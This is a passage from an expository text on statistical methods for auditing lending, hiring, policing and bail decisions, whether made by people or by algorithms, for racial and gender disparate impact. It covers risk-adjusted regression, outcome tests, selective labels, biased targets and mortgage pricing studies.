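- Blood pressure at the first visit is an allowable reason for doctors to treat patients differently.
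- Neighborhood disadvantage is not allowable as an excuse for the disparity, but it may affect both treatment and health, so the analyst needs it to estimate what the medication does.

The analyst first weights the two racial groups so that they have the same mix of ages and sexes, and measures the disparity in blood pressure between them. The analyst then uses the factors on all three lists to estimate how a change in medication affects patients in the disadvantaged group. Finally, the analyst predicts what these patients' blood pressure would be if each received the treatment of a randomly chosen patient from the advantaged group with the same allowable characteristics. This shows how much of the disparity would remain.

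The same method could apply to an employer whose recruiters see the tool's recommendations and then decide whom to hire. The employer might count a required license as an allowable factor but not a career break. The analysis would estimate how many more women the recruiters would hire if the tool recommended women as often as men with the same license. It would still include career breaks, since they may influence the recruiters directly, but would not treat them as a justification for the gap.

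This improves on choosing between two flawed regressions, but it needs stronger assumptions. The data must include every important factor that affects both the recommendation and the hiring decision. It must also include men and women with comparable allowable characteristics, and some women like those in the analysis must have received each possible recommendation. If the tool never recommends a woman with a long career break, the records contain no evidence of how recruiters would respond to such a recommendation.

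The main objection is that someone still has to decide what goes on the lists. Jackson and colleagues accept that these decisions are ethical judgments, and argue that stating them openly makes the result easier to understand and debate. In a lawsuit, the two sides would probably submit different lists, but the court could see which entries they disagree about and ask for the result under each list.

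### Reporting several sets of controls

An auditor can provide the same information with ordinary regressions by reporting the gap under several sets of controls, as Ayres did with qualifications and diplomas. For the lender from the earlier example, the report might look like this:

| Controls | Gap in approval rates | What the lender has to defend |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 points | Nothing |
| Income | 9 points | Using income |
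| Income, debts and late payments | 4 points | Using debts and late payments as well |
| All 400 inputs | 0 points | Using every input |

Suppose the plaintiffs accept income as legitimate but object to the other factors, while the lender defends income, debts and late payments. Their dispute over debts and late payments concerns 5 points of the gap. Even if the lender wins it, the lender still has to name the other inputs that account for the remaining 4 points and explain why it is entitled to use them, rather than simply point to the zero in the last row.

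If the gap is about the same under every set of controls, the parties can stop arguing about those controls. If it disappears only when the auditor adds one factor, the parties should focus their evidence on that factor. If the gap changes direction, the auditor has reason to examine subgroups before saying which group the system favors. How much the gap shrinks with each added control also depends on the order in which the auditor adds them, as in the pay decompositions.

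Like the expert in Greiner's proposal, the auditor should make these choices before seeing the results. A good plan is to start with the factors both sides accept, then add disputed factors in groups that share a justification, such as ability to repay or the cost of processing the loan. The accounting paper *Out of Control* warns against the "kitchen sink" approach, in which researchers add as many controls as they can and assume this improves the model.

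The true gap may be larger than the highest figure in the table or smaller than the lowest. Every set in the table could omit the same legitimate factor, such as the size of the loan requested, or use the same inaccurate record of income. Adding a control can also make a gap larger, as performance rankings did in *Bazemore*. The range shows how much the result depends on the choices the auditor tried, so a narrow range is reassuring only if those choices include the ones the two sides dispute.

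## Comparing people with the same predicted outcome

A lender mainly wants to know whether an applicant will repay. If two applicants are equally likely to repay, the lender has little business reason to approve one and reject the other, whatever their ZIP codes or years at the same address. An auditor might therefore estimate each applicant's chance of repaying and check whether the lender treats applicants with the same chance alike, rather than argue over four hundred inputs.

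Jung and colleagues call this method risk-adjusted regression. It controls only for risk, meaning a person's estimated probability of the outcome the decision-maker cares about, such as default or good job performance. A factor can then justify a gap between groups only to the extent that it predicts that outcome. If people who took a career break do slightly worse in a job, the break justifies only a small difference in hiring rates. Ayres wanted to do something similar by capping a coefficient, but risk-adjusted regression derives the limit from the data, so nobody has to defend a cap for each factor.

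### The three steps

The auditor trains a model on people whose outcomes are known, such as past borrowers, to predict default from everything on record. The auditor then uses the model to estimate the risk of default for every applicant, including those the lender rejected.

"Everything on record" can include race and sex, even though the lender is not allowed to use them. Leaving out such traits can make predictions less accurate. For example, women released from custody reoffend less often than men with similar criminal histories, so a model that ignores sex will overestimate their risk. But Grossman, Nyarko and Goel warn in *Reconciling Legal and Empirical Conceptions of Disparate Impact* that including a protected trait can hide statistical discrimination, the use of group membership as a proxy for something the decision-maker can't observe. If an employer rated all women lower because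 women left the job sooner on average, a risk model that included sex would make this practice look justified. An auditor can estimate risk with and without the protected trait and report any difference.

The second step is a regression of the decision on group and risk:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × group + g(risk)

Here p is the probability of a favorable decision, and g is a curve describing how decisions vary with risk. If b is zero, people with equal risk have the same chance of that decision, whatever their group.

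Sorting applicants into two risk levels shows what this does. Suppose 100 white and 100 Black people apply to the invented lender, which approves 60 and 45 of them:

| Estimated risk | White applicants | White approvals | Black applicants | Black approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 60 | 54 (90%) | 50 | 40 (80%) |
| High | 40 | 6 (15%) | 50 | 5 (10%) |

The gap is 10 percentage points among low-risk applicants and 5 among high-risk ones. Since 110 of the 200 applicants are low-risk, the average gap is 0.55 × 10 + 0.45 × 5, or about 8 points. Differences in risk therefore account for about 7 of the 15 points in the raw gap.

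The shape of g matters when software makes the decision. If a lender rejects everyone above 10 percent risk, its approval rate drops from 100 percent to zero at that point, and a smooth curve fits such a drop badly. Jung and colleagues suggest instead dividing risk into narrow bands and comparing people within each band.

The third step checks how wrong the risk estimates would have to be to change the conclusion. The estimates may be wrong because the decision-maker knew something that is missing from the data. For example, a police officer may search a pedestrian after hearing a suspicious answer that nobody wrote down. The people officers search would then be more dangerous than their records suggest, and a model trained on those searches would overestimate the risk of people who weren't searched.

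Jung and colleagues imagine one unrecorded fact of this kind. They assume values for how common it is in each group and how much it raises the odds of a search and of finding something. They then recalculate the gap under many combinations of these values and report the smallest and largest results.

A later version of the work, which also explicitly covers algorithmic decisions, has a simpler check in its supplement. *Supporting Information for Measuring Disparate Impact in Human and Machine Decisions*, by Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, assumes only that the estimated risks differ from the true ones by no more than some amount on average. A computer then finds the smallest and largest gaps consistent with that limit and the observed outcomes. The lender's 8-point gap might, for instance, stay above zero for any average error up to 3 percentage points. The lender would then have to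 argue that the average error is larger. This is easier to explain to a judge than three assumptions about an imaginary fact.

### Police stops in New York

Jung and colleagues tested the method on 2.2 million police stops of pedestrians in New York City between 2008 and 2011. Officers could frisk people they had stopped (pat down their outer clothing) if they suspected a weapon. Frisks suit the method because they have a clear purpose and the police recorded whether they found a weapon.

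Officers frisked 44 percent of the white people they stopped, 57 percent of the Black people and 58 percent of the Hispanic people. To estimate risk, the researchers trained a model on frisks from 2008 and 2009 and applied it to stops from the next two years. The odds of a frisk, relative to those for white people, depended heavily on the controls:

| Controls | Black | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 1.7 | about 1.7 |
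| Everything recorded before the frisk | about 1.2 | about 1.2 |
| Estimated risk | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Estimated risk and location | 2.0 | 1.6 |

Controlling for everything made the disparity look small because of included-variable bias. For example, one control was "furtive movements," which correlated with race but predicted weapons poorly.

Controlling for risk increased the disparity. The model estimated that 2.7 percent of the white people stopped had a weapon, compared with 1.5 percent of the Black people and 1.7 percent of the Hispanic people. If officers had frisked according to risk, they would have frisked white people more often.

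The researchers also simulated stops in which they knew the correct answer. They used the real data to estimate how the chances of a frisk and of a weapon depended on the recorded facts other than race, then generated 10 million stops from those estimates. The simulated officers never used race, much like a learned model with no field for it. At equal risk, the odds of a frisk were still 1.6 times as high for Black people as for white people, and 1.7 times as high for Hispanic people as for white people.

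On 100,000 of the simulated stops, a regression with all the controls showed almost no racial difference and so missed the disparate impact. Risk-adjusted regression on the same stops gave estimates very close to the true figures.

The simulation was a favorable test because the analyst had nearly all the information that determined the simulated frisks. The researchers then deleted 20 fields describing why each stop took place and ran the sensitivity check, assuming that an unrecorded fact could triple the odds of a frisk and the odds of finding a weapon. The resulting ranges included the true disparities. Under the same assumption, Black and Hispanic people in the real data still had higher odds of being frisked than white people with equal risk.

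Finding weapons may not be the only legitimate reason for a frisk. The police could argue that frisks deter crime more in some neighborhoods than in others. Controlling for the precinct and the type of place partly addresses this argument, and substantial disparities remained after doing so. But controlling for location can also bring back included-variable bias, because controlling for precinct is justified only to the extent that frisks really are more useful in some precincts than in others.

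A single figure can also hide a reversal, as in the pay studies. Officers frisked low-risk Hispanic people more often than low-risk Black people, but they frisked high-risk Black people more often than high-risk Hispanic people. Which of the two groups fared worse overall therefore depends on how the analyst averages across risk levels. Officers frisked white people less often than either group at every risk level, so comparisons with white people do not have this problem.

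### Finding an alternative policy

A risk-adjusted gap shows that a practice harms a group more than risk can justify. Grossman and colleagues point out that such a gap doesn't identify a less discriminatory alternative, which a plaintiff may need at the last step of a disparate impact case. They propose constructing one from the same risk estimates by selecting everyone above a single risk threshold, then comparing the result with the actual policy.

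In their invented example, police search 25 percent of the Black drivers they stop and 10 percent of the white drivers. The agency estimates that it could have found as much contraband by searching only drivers with more than a 10 percent risk of carrying it. It would then have searched 20 percent of Black drivers and 15 percent of white drivers, reducing the ratio of Black to white search rates from 2.5 to 1.33.

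Grossman and colleagues applied both methods to about 1.5 million stops by large California police agencies in 2022. Officers searched Black and Hispanic people considerably more often than white people of comparable risk. The researchers also found threshold policies that would have recovered more contraband with fewer searches and smaller racial disparities.

Police could object that an officer on the street can't run a complicated model before each search. A company that already scores applicants by computer can't make that objection as easily. But its existing system may already select everyone above a threshold. The alternative would then have to use better predictions, different data or a different target.

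### The older outcome test

The economist Gary Becker proposed a test that compares how decisions turned out and needs no list of controls. If Black borrowers repay their loans more often than white borrowers, the lender may be applying a stricter standard to Black applicants and approving only those who are exceptionally safe.

The test can give the wrong answer even when a lender applies the same standard to everyone. In an example from Jung and colleagues, some white applicants have a 95 percent chance of repaying, some Black applicants have a 99 percent chance, and all other applicants have a 50 percent chance. The lender approves everyone whose chance is at least 90 percent. White borrowers then repay 95 percent of the time and Black borrowers 99 percent, so the test wrongly indicates discrimination against Black applicants.

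Borrowers who only just qualified reveal a lender's standard, but the repayment rate averages over everyone who got a loan. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality. Risk-adjusted regression avoids it by comparing decisions about applicants with the same level of risk. In the example, the lender approves everyone with a 95 or 99 percent chance of repaying and nobody with a 50 percent chance, whatever their race.

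The problem can also produce misleading results in real data, as Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016) found in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, a study of 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina. Their alternative, the threshold test, jointly estimates each group's distribution of risk and the cut-off that officers applied to it. Jung and colleagues, two of whom helped develop the test, caution that its results depend partly on assumptions about the shape of those distributions and that using it takes considerable statistical knowledge.

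A simpler approach combines the outcome test with a comparison of decision rates. *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024) proves that, under a common assumption about the groups' risks, at least one of the two tests must be correct, so an auditor can rely on the result when they agree. For example, if a lender approves Black applicants less often and the approved ones repay more often, both tests indicate that the lender holds Black applicants to a stricter standard. If the tests disagree, the auditor learns little. The assumption held approximately in data on lending, education and criminal justice. In 2.8 million police stops in California, the combined test found widespread racial discrimination.

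Hiring software often ranks people instead of accepting or rejecting them. *An Outcome Test of Discrimination for Ranked Lists* (2021) compares people in adjacent places on the list. Someone in tenth place should do at least as well on average as someone in eleventh. If women ranked directly below men are better workers than those men, the ranking is probably biased against women.

Infra-marginality matters less in a long list because neighboring candidates are nearly equal. If the quality of 99 candidates is drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, the average difference between neighbors is 0.01. A bias smaller than this can still escape detection. The auditor also has to find out how both neighbors performed, which is difficult if the employer hired only one of them.

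Outcome tests can also miss discrimination based on accurate predictions. Suppose a lender uses race to predict default accurately and applies the same risk cut-off to everyone. The borrowers who barely qualify will default equally often in each group, so even a perfect outcome test will not detect that the lender used race. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2020) found evidence of both this kind of statistical discrimination and racial bias among New York judges, and concluded that outcome tests cannot rule out every violation of anti-discrimination law.

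### People whose outcomes nobody sees

A lender never learns whether the people it rejected would have repaid, and an employer never sees the work of people it didn't hire. Researchers call this the selective labels problem because the target, or label, is known only for people an earlier decision-maker selected.

Lenders observe repayment only for the applicants they approved, which can bias both the scoring model and the audit. Suppose loan officers used to approve applicants with bad credit only if they made a good impression in an interview. The data would show borrowers with bad credit repaying fairly well. A model trained on those data would be too optimistic about people with bad credit who had never passed an interview, and an auditor who estimated risk from the same data would make the same mistake.

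Bail decisions offer a partial solution. Judges in New York City decide whether to release defendants before trial, and the courts assign cases to judges more or less at random within a given court and period. Some judges release far more people than others. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2021) used those differences to estimate what would happen if a judge released everyone.

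Suppose one judge releases 70 percent of Black defendants, and 30 percent of those released fail to appear in court or get arrested again. A second judge releases 80 percent, with a misconduct rate of 34 percent, and a third releases 90 percent, with a rate of 38 percent. Because cases are assigned randomly, the three judges see similar defendants. Extending the trend to a judge who releases everyone gives a misconduct rate of 42 percent. The analyst then repeats the calculation for white defendants.

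Arnold and colleagues used 595,186 cases heard by 268 judges between 2008 and 2013. They estimated that 34.6 percent of white defendants and 43.6 percent of Black defendants would commit misconduct if released. They then trained an algorithm to predict misconduct without race, ethnicity or sex, and had it recommend releasing 73 percent of defendants, the city's actual rate.

To audit the algorithm, they needed the share of each group that the algorithm would release and who would then commit misconduct. They extended trends across judges in the same way and estimated this share at 22.6 percent of white defendants and 21.3 percent of Black defendants. Dividing by the misconduct rates gives the algorithm's release rate among people who would commit misconduct, which is 65 percent for white defendants (22.6 / 34.6) and 49 percent for Black defendants (21.3 / 43.6). Among people who would not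 commit misconduct, the gap was much smaller and not statistically distinguishable from zero.

The average gap between white and Black defendants who would behave the same way was 7.9 percentage points, about three-quarters of the raw 10.4-point gap. A simpler scoring formula produced a gap of 6.7 points. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022) found a comparable pattern for the judges, with about two-thirds of the raw release gap due to disparate impact.

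Selective labels mattered little in this case. An estimate that used only the released defendants was 1.2 points lower, a difference of borderline statistical significance. But New York released nearly three-quarters of its defendants. If an employer hires only 2 percent of applicants, the auditor has to extrapolate the trend from that hiring rate to 100 percent, and the resulting estimate will be very unreliable.

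The method also needs decision-makers who differ in leniency and receive cases at random. Software that applies one cut-off to everyone provides no such variation. A lender could create variation by approving a small random sample of applicants just below the cut-off and recording how many repay. This would cost money, but it would also give the lender better data for training its next model. The sample would provide less information about applicants far below the cut-off unless the lender also approved some of them.

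Correcting for missing outcomes can improve an algorithm as well as an audit. In *Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2025) adjusted the inputs to bail algorithms to remove differences between white and Black defendants who would behave the same way if released. The adjusted algorithms showed no discrimination by the researchers' measure and made more accurate predictions.

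### Equal risk or equal behavior

Arnold and colleagues compare people who would actually behave the same way if released, while Jung and colleagues compare people who had the same estimated risk beforehand. The two methods can lead to opposite conclusions about the same decisions.

Grossman and colleagues show this with two groups of 100 defendants, the first with 30 high-risk people and the second with 40. High-risk defendants have a 40 percent chance of misconduct, and low-risk defendants have a 10 percent chance. A judge who can tell the two apart releases every low-risk defendant and detains every high-risk one.

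In the first group, 81 people would behave well if released, and the judge releases 63 of them, or 78 percent. In the second, 78 would behave well and the judge releases 54, or 69 percent. The judge also releases 37 percent of the people in the first group who would misbehave, compared with 27 percent in the second. The Arnold measure is therefore about 10 points, which would count as discrimination. Risk-adjusted regression finds no gap because the judge treats people with the same risk alike.

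Grossman and colleagues conclude that measures like Arnold's are unsuitable for assessing disparate impact, because the judge could reduce the gap only by detaining some low-risk people or releasing some high-risk people. The objection is strong when the decision-maker already has the best available information, because nobody can act on an outcome that hasn't happened yet.

Comparing people with the same predicted outcome is a weaker test when better information was available. Suppose a lender has detailed credit records for group A and can tell that half its members have a 2 percent chance of default and the other half have a 38 percent chance. The lender has almost no records for group B, so it assigns everyone in that group the average risk of 20 percent. If it lends only to people whose predicted risk is below 10 percent, half of group A get loans and nobody in group B does.

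Risk-adjusted regression would count this difference as justified, since 20 percent is a correct estimate given what the lender knows. But 80 percent of the people in each group would have repaid, and of those, the lender approves 61 percent in group A and none in group B. The Arnold measure detects this disparity, and the remedy might be to collect rent or utility payment records for group B. An auditor should ask whether the risk estimates are equally informative for each group before accepting that risk explains the gap.

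### When the target is biased

Both methods rely on the recorded outcome. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) stresses that people choose which outcome an algorithm predicts, and that the data may reflect past discrimination, as when arrest records are used to measure crime. If police patrol one neighborhood more heavily, its residents will be arrested more often even if they commit no more offenses. A model that accurately predicts arrests will then give them higher scores, and an auditor who controls for predicted arrests will find those scores justified.

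The bail studies share this weakness because their measure of misconduct includes new arrests. If police arrested Black defendants more readily for the same behavior, the studies overestimated how many of them would offend and probably understated the disparity. The frisk study used a better outcome measure because a person either had a weapon or didn't, although police learned this only about the people they frisked.

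The best-known example of a biased target comes from the health care algorithm that Bartlett and colleagues discussed, which used cost as a measure of illness. American hospitals and insurers used it to choose patients for extra help with complex illnesses. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues reported in *Science* that the algorithm predicted cost about equally well for Black and white patients.

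The researchers compared the algorithm's scores with the health records of about 50,000 patients at a large hospital. Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Among patients whose scores were high enough to enroll them automatically, Black patients had about 26 percent more chronic illnesses than white patients. Care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because Black patients had less access to care.

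A risk-adjusted regression would have shown little disparity in this system with cost as the outcome, but a large disparity with illness as the outcome. The researchers calculated that selecting patients by health would have raised the Black share of enrollees from about 18 percent to 47 percent.

The developer confirmed the problem in its own national data on 3.7 million patients. Working with the researchers, it tried a target that combined health with cost, which reduced the measured bias by 84 percent. New York's insurance and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth, the developer's parent company, demanding that it address the problem. In 2024 the federal health department issued a rule requiring health care providers and insurers that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts to find and reduce discrimination from such tools.

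The researchers could detect the bias because the hospital had recorded both cost and illness. An employer may have only its managers' ratings, but an auditor may still be able to reduce the resulting error. Grossman and colleagues cite work by Zanger-Tishler and colleagues showing that when an outcome is recorded differently across groups, leaving some inputs out of the risk model can help it predict the true outcome more accurately. For example, a model of offending trained on arrests might be more accurate without neighborhood as an input if neighborhood mainly reflects where police patrol.

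### Reusing the model's own score

The easiest risk estimate for an auditor to get is the score from the system under audit, but using it makes the audit circular. If a lender approves everyone with a score below 10 percent, all applicants who score 7 percent get loans and all who score 12 percent are rejected, whatever their group. Controlling for the score in narrow bands will therefore always show no gap between groups, even if the score is wrong about one of them.

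An auditor who trains a new model on the same inputs, target and past loans as the lender's model will probably reproduce its errors. The audit needs outcomes that the lender's model was not trained on, such as repayments on loans made after that model went into use. Inputs that the lender did not use also help.

Suppose that, among borrowers who scored between 8 and 10 percent, 9 percent of white borrowers defaulted but only 5 percent of Black borrowers did. The score overestimates the risk of Black borrowers in that range. If the error continues above the cut-off, the lender is rejecting Black applicants who are safer than some of the white applicants it approves. A new risk model that includes race can detect this error, and the second-stage regression will then show a gap.

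Since the lender can't add race to its own formula, it might look for inputs that predict repayment better for Black applicants. The estimate for those above the cut-off remains uncertain until some of them get loans.

Controlling for the system's score is still useful for auditing the people who use it. If recruiters interview 50% of the men who score 80 and 40% of the women with the same score, the software did not cause that difference.

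### Lending, hiring and pricing

Lending comes closest to meeting the method's requirements. Lenders want to be repaid, they record missed payments, and few people dispute that a lender can refuse a loan because the applicant is likely to default. The main gap in the data is whether rejected applicants would have repaid. The lender's own conduct can also distort the outcome. A borrower who is charged a higher interest rate has larger payments and may default for that reason. A lender that readily gives some customers extra time will record fewer defaults among them. The auditor should compare loans with similar terms and check how the lender treats borrowers who fall behind.

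This comparison is much harder to make in hiring. Employers want several things from a worker, and the most common measure of success is a rating by a manager who may be biased. Some jobs have better measures, such as sales or error rates, but even sales depend on which territory a manager assigns. Each employer also hires only a small share of its applicants, and results can take a year or more to appear.

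Some hiring software may not predict performance. If it is trained to predict whether recruiters advanced similar candidates in the past, "risk" is the probability that a recruiter would have advanced the applicant. Controlling for it would treat any bias the recruiters had as a legitimate reason for the gap. An auditor who can't get a credible measure of performance would do better to report the gap under several sets of controls than to present one risk-adjusted figure.

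For prices, the auditor can replace the yes-or-no decision with the amount charged:

price = a + b × group + c × expected cost

If b is 40, members of the group pay $40 more than other customers who cost the company the same to serve. The equation suits insurance fairly well because insurers record the claims of everyone they cover. Large claims are rare, so the auditor needs data on many customers. The data also leave out people who found the price too high and went elsewhere.

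Companies may also raise prices for customers who are unlikely to shop around. To do this, they use a model that predicts how high a price each person will tolerate, with profit as its target instead of cost. If the auditor controls for expected profit, a group that pays more because its members have fewer competing insurers nearby will appear to be treated fairly. Controlling for expected cost keeps the extra charge in the measured price gap between groups, so the company has to justify it.

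## Regression audits of credit and pricing systems

Most lenders do not publish what they expect each customer to cost them. American mortgages are a partial exception. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies, buy loans from lenders and guarantee them against default. In return, they charge the lender a fee, which they set from a published grid of credit scores and loan-to-value ratios (the loan as a share of the home's price). Paying the fee relieves the lender of most of the default risk.

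### Mortgages priced from a published grid

The grid gives an auditor something that a learned model usually lacks, a written list of the legitimate factors. Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2022), in *Consumer-lending discrimination in the FinTech Era*, used it to compare interest rates. In simplified form, the regression is:

interest rate = a + b × group + an amount for each cell of the grid + error

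Here b is the average difference in rates between borrowers of different groups in the same cell. The auditor doesn't have to guess how risk rises as credit scores fall, because each cell has its own baseline rate. If two borrowers in one cell pay different rates, the lender can't easily say that one was more likely to default.

An early version of the study found that Black and Hispanic borrowers paid 7.9 basis points more than comparable borrowers on home purchase loans and 3.6 more on refinancing, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary, *Minority Borrowers Pay More, Even under Algorithmic Lending* (2019). A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point, so 7.9 basis points add about $158 a year to the interest on a $200,000 loan. At online lenders, which rely on algorithms instead of loan officers, the gap on home purchases was 5.3 basis points.

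The published version's results are less favorable to online lenders. Their gaps were similar to those of other lenders on loans backed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and smaller on some loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), which many borrowers with low credit scores or small down payments use. Bartlett and colleagues also reduced their estimate of the total cost to minority borrowers from $765 million a year to just over $450 million.

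An algorithm could produce such a gap without using race. The researchers suggest that lenders charge more where they face little competition or when borrowers are unlikely to shop around. Neither practice reflects credit risk, so b still includes the extra charge.

The grid does not cover every cost. A lender may have to buy back a loan that it documented badly, and a loan that the borrower repays early stops earning interest. Early repayment probably doesn't explain the gap, because Black and Hispanic borrowers are less likely to repay early, which makes their loans more valuable to investors (Zhang and Willen 2021, *Do Lenders Still Discriminate?*).

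### The objection about upfront points

Borrowers pay for a mortgage through both the interest rate and upfront charges. They can pay "discount points" at closing, each worth 1 percent of the loan, to get a lower rate, or accept a higher rate and have the lender cover some of their closing costs, which amounts to paying negative points. A borrower with little cash may prefer the higher rate, and a regression that compares only interest rates will then make it look as if the lender overcharged them.

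In *Do Minorities Pay More for Mortgages?* (2020), Bhutta and Hizmo raised this objection to the work of Bartlett and colleagues, who had not observed discount points. Bhutta and Hizmo, then economists at the Federal Reserve Board, studied nearly 970,000 FHA loans from 2014 and 2015. Compared with white borrowers, Black borrowers paid interest rates about 8 basis points higher and Hispanic borrowers paid rates about 10 basis points higher. Controlling for credit score, location, week and lender reduced both gaps to 2 or 3 basis points.

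Bhutta and Hizmo also had data on discount points for about 158,000 of the loans, from a platform that lenders use to lock in rates. Black borrowers paid 0.08 points less than similar white borrowers, or $160 less on a $200,000 loan. At any given interest rate, the groups paid almost exactly the same points. They concluded that lenders offered everyone the same trade-off between interest rate and points, and that the two groups chose differently.

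This is good evidence against disparate treatment in FHA pricing. It is a weaker answer to a disparate impact claim, because lenders earned more when borrowers chose higher rates. Investors pay more for high-rate loans, and lenders kept part of the extra. They earned about $130 more on a typical loan to a Black borrower than on one to a white borrower. Bhutta and Hizmo thought it unlikely that loan officers had steered minority borrowers toward high-rate loans, but they could not rule it out. If steering did occur, the borrower's choice of points is a tainted variable.

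Controlling for points in the regression is not enough either. Suppose lenders assign each borrower one of two menus at random. The good menu offers 4 percent with one point or 4.25 percent with none. The bad menu offers 4.25 percent with one point or 4.5 percent with none. Half of each racial group gets each menu, but three-quarters of the white borrowers pay the point, compared with one-quarter of the Black borrowers.

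Black and white borrowers who paid the same points had the same average rate. But among borrowers with a 4.25 percent rate, white borrowers paid 0.75 points on average and Black borrowers paid 0.25. An auditor who controls for points finds no gap, while one who controls for the rate wrongly concludes that lenders favored Black borrowers. The same kind of error could hide a worse menu of rates and points for Black borrowers.

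Zhang and Willen call this the menu problem. Their solution assumes only that any borrower is better off with a lower rate and fewer points than with a higher rate and more points. They compared similar borrowers who took out loans from the same lender in the same county in 2018 and 2019, and used those loans to calculate the smallest difference in menus that could explain the pattern.

On conforming loans, the kind Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy, Zhang and Willen found that Black borrowers would have accepted a rate at least 1.7 basis points higher to get white borrowers' menus, which is at least $34 a year on a $200,000 loan. For Hispanic borrowers the figure was 1.5 basis points. They detected no difference on FHA loans. So Bhutta and Hizmo appear to be right about the FHA market they studied. Bartlett and colleagues appear to be right that a gap exists on conforming loans, though it may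 be much smaller than they first reported.

A study by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, a bank regulator, found that Black and Hispanic borrowers paid about six basis points more in interest on conventional purchase loans, which have no government insurance, and also paid more in total loan costs, according to National Mortgage News' *FDIC study finds minorities pay thousands more to refinance*. If they had only accepted a higher rate in exchange for lower upfront costs, their loan costs should have been lower. This makes it harder to attribute the whole rate gap to a shortage of cash at closing.

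### Denials in the public data

There is no comparable grid for deciding who should get a loan. The main evidence comes from the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act of 1975, which requires most lenders to report each application, its outcome and the applicant's race. Since 2018 the reports have also included the loan-to-value ratio and the debt-to-income ratio, the share of a borrower's monthly income that goes to debt payments. Lenders report credit scores too, but the government withholds them from the public files to protect applicants' privacy.

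In *How We Investigated Racial Disparities in Federal Mortgage Data*, written for the news organization The Markup, Martinez (2021) fitted a logistic regression to 2.4 million applications from 2019 for conventional loans to buy a home the applicant would live in. The 17 variables included race, income, loan amount, property value, and the debt-to-income and loan-to-value ratios. Martinez described Black applicants as 1.8 times as likely to be denied as similar white applicants, with figures of 1.7 for Native American, 1.5 for Asian and Pacific Islander, and 1.4 for Hispanic applicants.

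These figures are odds ratios, but for race they are close to the ratios of denial rates because denials are fairly rare. If lenders deny 5 percent of white applicants, an odds ratio of 1.8 means that they deny 8.7 percent of similar Black applicants, which is 1.7 times the rate. The difference is much larger for another of the article's figures, which described applicants with debt-to-income ratios of 50 percent or more as nearly 46 times as likely to be denied as those with healthy ratios. If lenders deny 5 percent of the healthy group, that odds ratio implies that they deny about 71 percent of the high-debt group, which is 14 times the rate. A rate 46 times as high would be 230 percent, which is impossible.

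The American Bankers Association and the Mortgage Bankers Association, which represent lenders, objected that the analysis lacked credit scores. Credit scores affect lending decisions and differ between groups. For conforming conventional loans, the median score was 724 for Black applicants and 759 for white applicants. By the omitted-variable formula, leaving scores out therefore probably exaggerated the gap, but the trade groups did not show by how much.

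Individual lenders had the missing data. Fairway Independent Mortgage said that its own analysis, which controlled for credit, found no statistically significant disparities. Movement Mortgage also cited an internal analysis but gave no specifics. A court following *Bazemore* would want to see those regressions before giving the objection much weight.

Martinez also controlled for the white share of the population in the property's neighborhood, which may have hidden part of the gap. If lenders were stricter in Black neighborhoods, that control would absorb some of the effect, much as in the redlining example. The 1.8 could be too low for this reason, though it could also be too high for another.

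Chernin, Oka and Oswald (2025), in *When Mortgage Data Can't Prove Discriminatory Lending*, make the industry's case in more statistical terms. They work for Cornerstone Research, a consulting firm that companies hire for economic evidence in lawsuits. They randomly selected ten large lenders from the 2024 data and found that the public variables explained at most 56 percent of the variation in any lender's decisions. They argue that statistics can identify a lender worth investigating, but that concluding it discriminated usually requires reading the loan files.

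A low R² means the regression predicts individual decisions poorly, but it doesn't show that the missing factors differ by race. The estimated gap can also be wrong when R² is high, as in Ayres's diploma example.

Chernin and colleagues also give the example of a lender that rejects everyone with a recent bankruptcy. They say that if minority applicants are more likely to have one, a regression that omits bankruptcies may find discrimination where there is none. Their point holds for disparate treatment, but in a disparate impact case the bankruptcy rule itself could be the challenged practice, as Duke Power's diploma rule was. Reading the files would only confirm that the lender had applied its rule.

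### Adding credit scores

Researchers at federal agencies can use the confidential version of the data, which includes credit scores. Lewis-Faupel and Tenev (2024), in *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Mortgage Lending*, are economists at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which regulates national banks. They studied about 4.1 million applications from 2018 and 2019 for standard 30-year purchase loans, and the interest rates on 3.8 million such loans. Their main controls were credit score, debt-to-income ratio and loan-to-value ratio. The gaps between Black and white borrowers were:

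| Controls | Gap in denial rates | Gap in interest rates |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.4 percentage points | 17.8 basis points |
| The three factors, as straight lines | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| The three factors, in narrow bands | 3.2 | 0.2 |
| Every combination of the bands | 3.2 | 0.4 |
| Every combination, plus the lender | 2.7 | 1.0 |

The second and third rows use the same factors, but grouping them into bands cuts the denial gap by a third and nearly eliminates the interest-rate gap. Denials jump when a credit score is too low or debts exceed half of income, and a straight line fits those jumps badly. An auditor who used a straight line for each factor would have blamed the lenders for some of the error caused by the model's poor fit.

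The last row compares people who went to the same lender. For Hispanic borrowers, this reduces the interest-rate gap from 9.6 basis points to 2.0, so most of the gap that remained after the credit controls came from their using more expensive lenders. The 2.0 figure is the relevant one for judging how lenders treat their own customers, while the 9.6 figure better describes what Hispanic borrowers face in the market, where no single lender may be responsible for the difference.

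Credit scores therefore do not fully explain the denial gap. White applicants for these loans had a 5.3 percent chance of denial, so with an extra 2.7 percentage points, lenders denied similar Black applicants about one and a half times as often. Lewis-Faupel and Tenev also calculated how strong a missing factor would have to be to account for the gaps. A factor that predicted both race and the outcome as strongly as credit score does could explain some of the price gaps but not the denial gaps. They caution that several weaker explanations remain, and they do not present the gaps as a test of discrimination.

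### Software that cannot see race

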